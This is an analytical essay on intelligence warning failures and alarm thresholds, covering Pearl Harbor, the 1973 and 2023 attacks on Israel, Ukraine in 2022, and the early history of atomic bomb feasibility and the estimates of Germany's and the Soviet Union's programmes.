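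Evidence usually varies in strength, with more or fewer troops at a border or a more or less reliable source, so the office has to decide how much is enough to sound the alarm. If it requires less, it catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in quiet weeks and another of the same width, centred higher, in attack weeks. If the office misses 10 attacks in 100 and has false alarms in 5% of quiet weeks, cutting its misses to 1 in 100 by requiring less evidence would increase false alarms to about 27% of quiet weeks.

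| Over 10,000 weeks | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original office | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Same evidence, warning more readily | 99 | about 2,715 | 3.5% |
| Better evidence, with false alarms in 1% of quiet weeks | 90 | 99 | 48% |

Only better evidence, of the kind that the water message produced at Midway, lets an office reduce one error without increasing the other.

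A forecaster can also look accurate by never warning. In a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Betts repeats a story about a man who worked in the research department of the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year people came to him predicting war, and every year he denied it. He boasted that he was wrong only twice, a success rate of about 96%, but he had missed both world wars.

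### How likely is likely enough

Whether a 15% chance justifies an alarm depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability of an attack, c the cost of a needless alarm, and L the loss that a timely alarm prevents, after subtracting the cost of the alarm itself. Sounding the alarm costs c if no attack comes, so its expected cost is (1 − p)c. Staying silent costs L if the attack does come, so its expected cost is pL. The alarm is the better choice when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to:

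p > c/(c + L)

If a timely alarm would prevent 99 times as much harm as a needless one causes, leaders should act at any probability above 1%. The office in the example can be doing its job well even though only 15% of its alarms are right, because acting on them is worthwhile whenever a timely alarm prevents more than 5.5 times the harm a needless one causes.

Both quantities are harder to pin down than the formula suggests. L depends on timing, since a late alarm prevents little. According to Science News' *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, an alert that leaves people time to take cover may have to go out before anyone knows how strong the earthquake will be. Lin (2019), in *Earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms but it's still worth it*, reports on a simulation by scientists at the US Geological Survey and two Californian universities,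 who concluded that it is better to accept the extra false alarms. That makes sense when a false alarm means a few minutes under a desk, but not necessarily when it means calling up an army.

The cost c can grow with each false alarm, because people stop listening. In Birmingham, Alabama, almost 80% of tornado warnings were false, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and a local forecaster had no doubt that the false alarms killed people in the 2011 season. After the tornado that year in Joplin, Missouri, the National Weather Service found that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent. This evidence comes from one forecaster's opinion and a survey of survivors, so it doesn't show how many more people would have taken shelter if earlier warnings had been better. *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing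 note for people who issue warnings, advises them to state the uncertainty in every warning and to explain afterwards why an alarm was false. This may reduce the damage, but only if the audience can work with probabilities.

### Warn now or wait

The formula treats the alarm as a single decision, but an analyst usually has a third choice, which is to wait a day for better evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a model of this choice and applied it to the days before Pearl Harbor. Their imaginary analyst works for the Navy's War Plans Division. Every 12 hours from 27 November 1941, she either alerts the service chiefs to a carrier attack on one of six targets or waits. The calculation has four steps:

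1. She gives each target a probability, and considers whether the Japanese carriers have urgent or leisurely orders. Once she has counted the diplomatic breakdown of late November and a report of two new Japanese task forces, Manila Bay stands at 85.5% and Oahu at 9.5%.
2. She works out how soon the carriers could arrive. Blum and Paté-Cornell divide the Pacific into triangles and let the carriers move between them at 27 knots, usually towards their target. The crisis begins when they come within 300 nautical miles of it.
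3. She updates her estimate of where the carriers are now from what the radio listeners heard, which in every period was nothing.
4. She compares the expected cost of an alert now with the expected cost of waiting, given how much time each response needs. Oahu needs two days' notice, and Singapore and Borneo need seven.

The third step treats radio silence as evidence of where the carriers were. American analysts were used to heavy radio traffic in the Japanese-held islands of the central Pacific, including the Marshalls. Blum and Paté-Cornell therefore put the chance of a silent half-day at 20% if the carriers were in those islands, against 80% in the open ocean and 50% near most of the targets. If an analyst starts out thinking the Marshalls and the empty North Pacific are equally likely, and the listening stations are working, one silent half-day makes the North Pacific four times as likely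 as the Marshalls, and two make it sixteen times as likely.

The chance of an attack on Oahu rose with each silent period but stayed small. Even on 6 December, the modeled chance of an attack within seven days was only 2.5%. Yet under the model, an Oahu alert was already justified on 2 December, when the probability was too low to show up on the paper's chart. This is because Blum and Paté-Cornell assumed a loss of 1 from an unwarned attack on Oahu and a loss of 0.00001 from an alert. They count the loss from an alert whether or not an attack follows, so an alert is justified at a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

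They say these costs rest on their own "sense of history", because they found no document in which the chiefs compared them. They also warn that the date is sensitive to the assumed losses and to how readily the carriers keep moving. So the result is not evidence that a competent analyst would have warned Hawaii in time. The more useful finding is that warnings should include unlikely disasters as well as the most likely event, which Stark's war warning did not do.

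The carriers' radio silence was probably less informative than the paper implies. Blum and Paté-Cornell put the chance of silence at 80% for carriers in home waters too, so silence alone could not show whether they were in port or at sea. The model moves them out to sea largely because it assumes that a force with urgent orders has only a 5% chance of staying put in any half-day. It also starts them, with certainty, in southern Japan, where a mistaken American report had placed them. The Army's list of likely Japanese objectives left out Hawaii. Blum and Paté-Cornell added Oahu because some reports warned that Japan might act "unpredictably", which is a defensible reason, but they already knew that Japan had attacked it.

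The model also omits some of the harm that false alarms do. It assumes the carriers are certain to strike somewhere eventually, so an alert can be premature but never entirely false. Nobody in the model loses credibility by warning too early.

### Israel in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. Israeli intelligence had watched both armies assemble, but its analysts assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had bombers that could reach Israeli airfields and missiles that could deter Israeli raids on its cities, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption the Conception.

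The Conception had been a fair account of Egyptian thinking, and it had good evidence behind it, including documents that Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official and son-in-law of the late President Nasser, secretly gave to Israel. It became out of date in October 1972, when President Anwar Sadat told his generals to prepare for war with the weapons they had. They planned to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of the east bank under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and pursue their remaining aims through diplomacy.

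In the spring of 1973 several sources, including Marwan, warned of an attack in May. General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought it unlikely. The Chief of Staff, General David Elazar, took the warnings more seriously and put the army on an alert that lasted until August and cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds. No attack came. According to Betts, who had this from the political scientist Michael Handel, Elazar complained that after being wrong in May he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. The alert was still of some use, because the army took the opportunity to form new units faster.

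The signals that autumn were much stronger:

- On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack.
- From 1 October Egypt held a large exercise along the canal. Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote that the exercise was cover for a real attack. His superior did not pass this on.
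- On 4 and 5 October the Soviet Union hurriedly flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria.
- Aerial photographs taken on 4 October showed more artillery along the canal than Israeli analysts had ever seen there.

Most of this also fitted an innocent explanation. Egypt had held exercises near the canal before. Syria had lost about a dozen aircraft to Israeli fighters on 13 September and had reason to fear an attack. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, reprints a CIA report of 3 October in which a Syrian officer explained the build-up this way. The evacuation of the Soviet families was harder to explain, and it worried even analysts who believed in the Conception. On 5 October they wrote that the Egyptian deployment showed signs of an offensive, but they still judged the probability of war to be low.

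American analysts agreed with the Israelis. In its Watch Report of 4 October, the United States Intelligence Board called major hostilities unlikely in the immediate future. In its bulletin of 6 October, the CIA argued that for the "normally cautious" Syrian president a war now "would be suicidal". Bar (2025), a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, says in *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"* that American intelligence accepted the Israeli interpretation and fed it back to Israel, where it seemed to confirm what analysts already thought. If so, the American assessment gave Israel no independent evidence.

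According to Bar, Israeli intelligence also did not activate a wide range of its collection capabilities until the war had begun. These apparently included listening devices on Egyptian communications, which Zeira was reluctant to risk exposing. Elazar seems to have believed the devices were working, and if so, the lack of alarming reports from them would have reassured him.

Late on 5 October, Marwan met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London and told him that war would begin the next day. The news reached Israel's leaders at about four in the morning. Marwan's message pointed to an attack at sunset, but the attack came at about two in the afternoon. The army had counted on at least 48 hours' notice to call up its reserves but got about ten. Elazar wanted full mobilization and a pre-emptive air strike on Syria. Meir approved a large mobilization that morning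 but refused the air strike, fearing that Israel would lose American support if it fired first. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

This was probably a failure both to interpret the evidence and to choose the right threshold. The analysts called the probability of war "low", which gave ministers no way to weigh the risk against the cost of mobilizing. If "low" meant 5%, calling up the reserves was worthwhile as long as the loss it would prevent was more than 19 times the cost. Elazar put the standing army on high alert on 5 October and reinforced the Golan Heights, but he waited for one more sign before asking for the reserves. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* uses the case to argue against waiting for certainty. In the leaders' defence, mobilization might have alarmed Egypt and Syria into a war they had not yet decided on, and that risk adds seriously to the cost of mobilizing.

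### Betts on why reforms disappoint

After the war, Israelis proposed giving the prime minister an intelligence adviser, strengthening the Foreign Ministry's research department and ending military intelligence's dominance over national assessments. In *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Betts notes that the United States already had equivalents in its director of central intelligence, the State Department's research bureau and the civilian CIA. American analysts also misread the situation in October 1973. The comparison is imperfect because American officials had just abolished the Office of National Estimates, whose board used to question draft assessments. Still, it gives reason to doubt that reorganizing intelligence agencies will prevent the next surprise.

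Betts, who blamed leaders more than analysts, concluded that failures are inevitable. Evidence is ambiguous, so leaders fall back on what they already believe. Analysts hedge, which lets leaders interpret the assessment however they like. Reforms also fade once the disaster that prompted them is no longer recent, because they take time and money every day and seldom produce a visible benefit. Reforms that survive tend to replace one kind of error with another. The table follows the summary of his argument in Trujillo's *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (2012).

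| Reform | What it should prevent | What it brings instead |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the worst | Missed attacks | Heavy expense, and less sensitivity to the threats that are real |
| Merge or streamline agencies | Poor coordination | New weaknesses, while the old rivalries tend to return |
| Give leaders several competing analyses | Suppressed dissent | Leaders who choose the analysis that suits their policy |
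| Appoint a devil's advocate | Unexamined agreement | Weak arguments that gain respectability, or a ritual that people ignore |

Betts also gives real examples of opposite errors. A US Senate committee complained that policymakers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to finished analysis, and said this habit contributed to the failure to foresee the Cyprus crisis of 1974. In October 1973, analysts had set aside raw indicators because war was unlikely according to finished analysis. A rule of trusting finished analysis would have helped in the Cyprus case and done harm in 1973.

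Assuming the worst lowers an office's threshold for warning without improving its evidence, so the office misses fewer threats but raises more false alarms. The political cycle then reverses the change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Terrorism Risks and 'Timeless Problems'*, which discusses the attempted bombing of an airliner at Christmas 2009, describes how following up every fragment of a lead takes more and more staff until people tire of the waste, and how that attitude lasts until the next disaster.

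But the argument applies less to reforms that improve the evidence, such as more codebreakers or a way to test a hypothesis. Failures can also be inevitable and still become rarer. FAS's *In Print* (2007) quotes Betts's later view that "the best of intelligence systems will have big failures", but he accepts that modest reforms can make errors less frequent. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (Wirtz, 2024) traces a paradox to Betts: accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure, yet these failures cannot be eliminated. Kahn's account of Pearl Harbor is a reason to doubt that the signals are always there in a usable form.

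**A warning that works can look false.** If the defenders heed a warning and the enemy calls off the attack as a result, the warning seems to have been wrong, a point Betts takes from the historian Avi Shlaim. Grabo adds in *Warning Intelligence* that successful warnings may go unnoticed even within the government. Suppose that, in the worked example, half of the attackers call off the attack when they see the defenders on alert. The office's record would then show 45 hits and 540 apparent false alarms. A minister judging the office by that record would think about 8% of its alarms were right, when the true figure is 15%.

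The alert of May 1973 may belong in this category. Some historians think that Sadat meant to attack that spring and postponed it, perhaps because Syria was not ready or because a Soviet-American summit was near. Others think he was bluffing. Even if he did postpone, the Israeli alert may have had nothing to do with it. The alarm had damaged Elazar's credibility by October, but settling such a question takes the other side's records, which usually become available decades later, if at all.

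### The devil's advocate

One Israeli reform aimed directly at the Conception was a small review department in military intelligence, set up to argue against the prevailing assessment. People often call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite seems right". According to Bar, the department put forward hypotheses, even far-fetched ones, and worked out which signals would show that one of them was coming true. This is better than merely disagreeing, because collectors then know what to look for. The intelligence agencies also began to challenge one another's assumptions, though Bar suspects this was partly competition for politicians' attention.

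American officials tried to create something similar and failed. According to Marchio, William Colby, who had become CIA director a month before the war, wrote to Henry Kissinger on 27 October 1973 that "an automatic challenge" to the consensus had to become part of the analytical process. His staff spent about a year on a proposal. Most of the managers they interviewed disliked the idea. They said analysts could best argue out disagreements among themselves while drafting, and that a person known to be playing a role drifts towards extreme positions. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct. The staff observed that the versions managers would accept were generally those least likely to have any effect. No decision to adopt the idea followed.

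The officer's question is a good one, because if an advocate objects to every assessment, right or wrong, a leader learns nothing from the mere fact of an objection. The leader can learn only from the particular facts and arguments in it, or from an advocate who sometimes examines an assessment and concedes that it is sound. Some of the officials Marchio describes saw a narrower use, commissioning a worst-case analysis only where a mistaken majority view would do very serious harm, that is, where L is large.

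Israel's unit has been right at least once. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* reports that the devil's advocate had argued, against the view of naval intelligence, that Hezbollah possessed Iranian anti-ship missiles. In July 2006 one of these missiles hit the Israeli warship *Hanit* off Lebanon and killed four sailors. The paper's verdict on the unit is favourable but modest. It finds that groupthink and clashing egos persist in Israeli intelligence and that the unit partly contains them. A proper assessment would also need to count the unit's mistaken objections, but no public list of them exists.

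The hardest test came on 7 October 2023, when Hamas gunmen broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The prevailing view had been that Hamas was deterred and wanted quiet and economic relief. Israeli press accounts say that the head of the review department wrote papers questioning this view in the weeks before the attack. The papers did not change the assessment. They are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they pointed to a mass invasion.

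Dissent also came from outside the unit. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israeli officials had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages more than a year before the attack. It described rocket fire, drones to disable the cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing in large numbers. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit wrote that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan. A colonel responsible for Gaza thought the scenario fanciful. On the night before the attack, Israeli officers noticed that dozens of Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards. Officials later said that this had happened before without an attack. Officials discussed the signs that night and sent a small special team south, but raised no general alarm.

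Bar distinguishes surprises that come from a known threat from those that nobody had considered, and he puts both 1973 and 2023 in the first group. In 2023 Israeli intelligence had detailed knowledge of Hamas and of the attack plan itself. Israel also had a famous devil's advocate unit, yet it missed the attack, fifty years and a day after the 1973 war began. The unit may still have been useful, since nobody can know how many mistakes it prevented in between. But the failure suggests that an institution whose job is to disagree cannot make anyone agree with it, which is roughly what Betts predicted.

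### Ukraine in 2022

American and British intelligence did much better before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. By late October 2021 American officials were briefing President Biden on a probable attack, and in early November he sent the CIA director, William Burns, to Moscow to warn the Kremlin against it. In December American officials told journalists that Russia might use as many as 175,000 troops. Washington and London then published an unusual amount of intelligence, including alleged Russian plans to install a friendly government in Kyiv and to film a staged attack as a pretext for war. A week before the invasion, the British Ministry of Defence released a map of possible invasion routes. On 18 February Biden said he was convinced that President Putin had decided to invade.

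The Americans had plenty of opportunity to abandon their warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn some of them, which closely resembled Israel's experience in May 1973. Some news reports gave 16 February 2022 as the likely date of the invasion. When the day passed quietly, the Russian Foreign Ministry's spokeswoman mockingly asked Western journalists for a schedule of the next invasions so that she could plan her holidays. If Putin had called off the attack then, the Americans would have found it very hard to show that they had ever been right.

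Many people did not believe the American warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, France's chief of defence staff, told Le Monde after the invasion that the Americans had been right. French intelligence, he said, had thought that conquering Ukraine would have a monstrous cost and that Russia had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion started and had to leave overland. Some European officials also remembered the American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2002 and 2003, so a false alarm was still making officials less receptive to warnings almost twenty years later.

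The French argument resembles the CIA's in 1973, when it called a Syrian attack suicidal. In both cases, analysts made a sensible estimate of how much the attacker would lose in a war and concluded that it would not start one. Burkhard's services were right about the losses. But Putin apparently expected a quick victory, and Sadat had expected political gains from a limited war, so neither weighed the decision as the analysts had assumed. An analyst's judgement that an attack would be a mistake is therefore fairly weak evidence that it won't happen. The Americans gave more weight to preparations that would make little sense for a bluff, and reportedly also had intelligence on the Russian war plans.

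President Zelensky had a different objection, complaining in late January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. He told The Washington Post that August that if he had told Ukrainians the previous autumn to prepare for war, the country would have lost about $7 billion a month. In the formula, Ukraine's c was enormous, while a false alarm would mainly have embarrassed Washington. So Zelensky and Biden could have agreed on the probability and still disagreed about whether to sound the alarm. But Ukraine's L was also far larger, and many Ukrainians have since criticized Zelensky for not preparing the population. Ukraine called up reservists only on 23 February, although its forces moved many aircraft and air defences shortly before the first missiles landed.

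American officials correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but many of them expected Kyiv to fall within days. Six months earlier they had made the opposite mistake in Afghanistan, where they expected the government to hold out for months but it collapsed in August 2021. Pessimism about Ukraine's army seems to have made some Western governments slower to send heavy weapons that they thought the Russians would soon capture.

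## Recognizing the atomic bomb: feasibility, rival programmes and the Soviet test

Before the attacks on Israel and Ukraine, analysts knew roughly what the attacking army could do but disagreed about whether its leaders would use it. With the atomic bomb, people first had to judge whether such a weapon was possible, and then how close a rival was to having one, without an army on a border to photograph.

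### Fermi's ten per cent

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with Hahn until she fled Germany that summer, and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that uranium nuclei were splitting in two, a process Frisch named fission. One fission releases about twenty million times as much energy as one exploding molecule of TNT.

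A bomb would also need a chain reaction. Neutrons cause fission, so if each fission released two or more neutrons, these could split more nuclei, and the number of fissions would keep doubling. In January 1939 nobody had measured whether fission released enough neutrons for this. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York who had thought of chain reactions in 1933, wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on fission so that German physicists could not learn from them. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist in the city, said "Nuts!" to the idea.

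According to Szilard, their colleague Isidor Rabi asked Fermi to explain himself. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, and when Rabi pressed him for a figure, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi did so by playing down the danger while he did so by assuming it was real. Szilard told the story about twenty years later, so hindsight may have influenced the exact figure.

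Taken at face value, their statements suggest they disagreed more about how likely a danger must be to justify an alarm than about physics. Acting on a 10% chance is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent is more than nine times the harm of a needless alarm. Withholding fission papers for a year would have denied physicists some credit and slowed their progress, while publishing them risked helping Germany build a bomb. Given those stakes, Szilard had the stronger argument, even if the true chance was well below 10%.

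But secrecy works only if nearly everyone joins in. In March 1939 Szilard and Fermi, in separate experiments at Columbia University, found that each fission releases about two neutrons. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris made a similar measurement, refused to withhold it and published it in April. Physicists published nearly a hundred papers on fission within a year of the discovery, and anyone with access to a good library could read them.

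### Kilograms instead of tons

These papers still seemed to rule out a usable bomb. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, two forms of the element that differ in their number of neutrons. The fast neutrons from a fission mostly hit uranium-238, which absorbs some of them and slows them below the energy needed to split uranium-238. A chain reaction might still run if physicists slowed the neutrons with a material such as graphite, since slow neutrons split uranium-235 very easily. But each round of fissions would then take about a thousandth of a second, so the uranium would blow itself apart after releasing little energy.

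Estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ran to tons. In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, in a letter that Szilard helped to write, that a bomb carried by ship could destroy a port but might well be too heavy for an aircraft.

The decisive quantity was the critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction keeps going. In a smaller lump, too many neutrons escape through the surface. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist at Birmingham, published a formula for it in the autumn of 1939. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he put no numbers into it because physicists knew the necessary values only roughly. Around February 1940 Frisch, who had moved to Birmingham, asked Peierls what would happen with a large piece of pure uranium-235. Frisch had time for such questions because he was officially an enemy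 alien and could not join the laboratory's secret work on radar.

Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Nobody had measured how uranium-235 responds to fast neutrons. From theory, they assumed that nearly every collision splits the nucleus, and that each nucleus presents a target of about 10⁻²³ square centimetres.
2. A cubic centimetre of uranium, at the density they used, contains about 3.8 × 10²² nuclei. A neutron would therefore travel about 2.6 centimetres before hitting one.
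3. With 2.3 neutrons from each fission, Peierls's formula gave a critical radius of about 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres.
4. A sphere of that radius weighs about 600 grams.

Fast neutrons also solved the timing problem. It takes about 81 doublings to split as many nuclei as there are in a kilogram of uranium-235. At about a hundred-millionth of a second per doubling, the reaction ends in less than a millionth of a second, before the metal has moved far. Earlier estimates had implied a bomb that would need a ship to carry it, but the new one implied a bomb that a person could carry. Both men were astonished by their result, according to the Linda Hall Library.

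Frisch and Peierls got the details badly wrong. The chance of fission was about an eighth of what they had assumed, and a bare sphere of uranium-235 needs about 50 kilograms, some 80 times their figure. Their proposed method for separating the isotopes, which used around 100,000 heated tubes, did not work for uranium. According to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), their critical mass was far too low but their analysis was fundamentally sound. That seems fair, because the main question was whether a bomb would need tons of uranium or kilograms, and a bomber can carry 50 kilograms. But the errors made the project look much easier than it was, and nobody can say whether the British government would have pursued it in 1940 if the first estimate had been 50 kilograms.

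Mark Oliphant, the head of their laboratory, passed the memorandum to the government's scientific advisers. In April 1940 a committee under the physicist George Thomson, soon known as the MAUD Committee, began to study it. In their July 1941 report, the members wrote that they had started with more scepticism than belief. By then Franz Simon at Oxford had designed a separation plant on a different principle, so they could estimate what the material would cost as well as how much a bomb needed. They concluded that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

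American scientists were slower, although they had been at work since 1939. Their government's uranium committee was mainly interested in slow neutrons and power. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, had had the British reports for weeks, but when Oliphant visited in August 1941 he found that Briggs had locked them in his safe without showing them to the committee. The findings got further only after Oliphant went to see the leading American physicists himself. On 9 October Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's war research, described them to Roosevelt, who told him to press on.

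### The same papers in Germany

Frisch and Peierls had warned that Germany might well be developing the same weapon, since all the theoretical data were in print. The German army started a uranium project in September 1939, and that December Werner Heisenberg, the project's most eminent physicist, reported that uranium sufficiently enriched in uranium-235 would make an explosive of unprecedented power. In February 1942 army scientists put the amount needed for a bomb at 10 to 100 kilograms. An American committee had estimated 2 to 100 kilograms three months earlier.

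Unlike the American estimate, the German one did not lead to a crash programme. In June 1942 Heisenberg and his colleagues briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who concluded that a bomb could not affect the war. Research on a reactor continued on a small scale.

Heisenberg's understanding is much less clear. From July 1945 to January 1946, British intelligence held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded them with hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima on 6 August, Heisenberg at first refused to believe that it had been a uranium bomb. Hahn reminded him that he used to speak of 50 kilograms of uranium-235 and asked why he was now talking of two tons. Heisenberg said he had never worked it out because he never believed that anyone could get pure uranium-235.

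Later that evening he tried. He knew that a bomb needed about 80 doublings, so he treated the neutron's path as a random walk of 80 steps of 6 centimetres each. Such a walk ends about 54 centimetres from its starting point, and he concluded that the sphere needed that radius and weighed about a ton. A sphere of that size would actually weigh about twelve tons. He had also wrongly required the whole chain to stay inside the sphere, when a chain reaction grows as long as each fission causes more than one further fission on average. On 14 August he lectured to the others with the correct theory and a radius of just over 6 centimetres, which corresponds to less than 20 kilograms.

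Historians draw three conclusions from this. Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War*, argues that Heisenberg had understood the bomb for years and helped stifle it, and that nobody could have prepared the 14 August lecture from scratch in a week. Paul Lawrence Rose and the physicist Jeremy Bernstein think that Heisenberg got the physics wrong during the war and learned from the news that a bomb was possible. Mark Walker puts less weight on Heisenberg. He argues that the army knew roughly what a bomb would take and decided in early 1942 that German industry could not build one in time for a war its leaders still expected to end soon.

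The recordings give some support to each of these readings. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said on the first evening that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, on principle, and Hahn replied that he did not believe it. Max von Laue, another of the ten, later wrote that his companions had worked out this version of events together at Farm Hall. Heisenberg also said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the courage to recommend employing 120,000 men on the project. Walker's reading fits most of this without assuming that Heisenberg was a saboteur or a fool. Heisenberg's remark about pure uranium-235 is the most useful here. He apparently skipped the calculation that Frisch and Peierls made because he expected that the answer would not matter.

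### What the missing papers meant

In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron, and announced this in an American journal. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the armed forces, got hold of recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, concluded that Western scientists were secretly building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet programme. The bookseller Ptak quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's director, as recalling that the "complete lack of any American response" to the 1940 discovery helped to convince Soviet scientists that secret work was under way.

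Flerov had stronger evidence of secrecy than the lack of response to his own paper, which might simply have been dull. The field had produced about a hundred papers in its first year, and then the well-known names stopped publishing. Some of them had moved to radar, which would also have reduced the number of papers, but it was hardly plausible that physicists had lost interest in fission. Flerov was right about the secrecy, because from 1940 American physicists sent papers on fission to a committee that asked authors to hold them back. Szilard had wanted this secrecy, but it alerted a careful reader to the work it was meant to hide. The Americans had learned much less from the Japanese carriers' radio silence in 1941. Outsiders who watch AI companies today also have to work out what secrecy hides.

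Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. Soviet spies in London had obtained the MAUD Committee's findings in the autumn of 1941, well before Flerov wrote. The Wilson Center credits both scientists and intelligence reports with prompting Stalin to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943. Soviet physicists had also argued from open publications before the silence. In *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, Maslov (1941) told the defence commissar in February 1941 that published research, most of it foreign, pointed to a chain reaction in uranium-235 or enriched uranium. No bomb programme followed. Stalin's government apparently became receptive only after it stole proof that the British took the idea seriously.

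### Judging Germany by its reputation

In Britain, Peierls had used the same kind of evidence to assess Germany. He looked through German physics journals and published lists of university lectures to see where the physicists were. Most were in their usual places and teaching their usual courses, which suggested that Germany had not gathered its best scientists for a huge secret project. Paul Rosbaud, a scientific publisher in Berlin who secretly reported to British intelligence, also gave the impression that the German work was modest. By early 1944 British analysts had concluded that Germany had no large bomb programme.

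General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, did not regard the matter as settled, and some evidence suggested a serious German effort. In 1941 Fritz Reiche, a physicist who had just escaped from Berlin, brought a message that German physicists were working intensively on a uranium bomb under Heisenberg, and that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work. Germany controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. It was also demanding far more heavy water, which slows neutrons well, from a plant in Norway. Allied saboteurs and bombers attacked the plant, though the Germans wanted the heavy water for a reactor that never ran.

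Above all, the Americans judged the German programme by the quality of its scientists. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, emphasizes that analysts took a country's general scientific standing as an indicator of its progress on a bomb. Many American physicists had studied in Germany, knew that its project had started early, and assumed that Heisenberg would have seen what they had seen. They dismissed Japan as an atomic threat partly because they thought it had too few qualified physicists.

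The fear of a German bomb was a poor estimate of Germany's progress, but it was a defensible basis for policy because the harm if Germany had got the bomb first would have outweighed whatever the Allies spent to prevent it. Before the Normandy landings, Groves's staff even sent radiation detectors to England in case the Germans had contaminated the beaches. However, nobody had a strong reason to find out quickly how far Germany had got, because no plausible report would have been reassuring enough to stop the American project.

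The Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists that Groves sent to Europe behind the advancing armies, found out how far the German nuclear programme had got. Boris Pash commanded it, and the physicist Samuel Goudsmit was its scientific head. The mission learned early on that the German firm Auergesellschaft had taken a large stock of thorium, a possible nuclear fuel, from France, but Goudsmit's team traced the purchase to a plan to sell radioactive toothpaste after the war. In late November 1944 the mission reached Strasbourg, where Weizsäcker had been a professor, and Goudsmit read the papers Weizsäcker had left behind. They showed that in mid-1944 German scientists were still trying to get a reactor to work. Some officials suspected that the papers had been planted, so the search went on until April 1945, when the mission found the unfinished reactor in a cave at Haigerloch in south-west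 Germany.

By the end of 1944 the Americans had good evidence that Germany was not a nuclear threat, about a year after the British had reached the same view. The Manhattan Project was by then close to success, and it continued. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, is the only scientist known to have left because there was no longer a German bomb to fear.

### What the CIA estimated

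The Americans then judged Soviet science by its low reputation. In the spring of 1947 Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of Los Alamos, thought the Soviet Union was still a decade from a bomb, as Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb*. The three worked on detection at the Naval Research Laboratory.

The CIA's own estimates gave earlier dates for a Soviet bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces them from the first one. The table combines its account with the surviving documents.

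| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| 15 December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| 6 July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 1 July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if Soviet reactors used only heavy water | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

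The entry for July 1948 comes from the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum that the agency's director, Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent to President Truman. An online transcription dates it 25 July, but the scanned CIA original is dated 6 July. Hillenkoetter wrote that mid-1950 was the earliest date by which it was "remotely possible" that the Soviet Union would have a bomb, and that mid-1953 was the most probable date. He told Truman that it was impossible to determine the project's exact status, and that the analysts had to project from American, British and Canadian experience.

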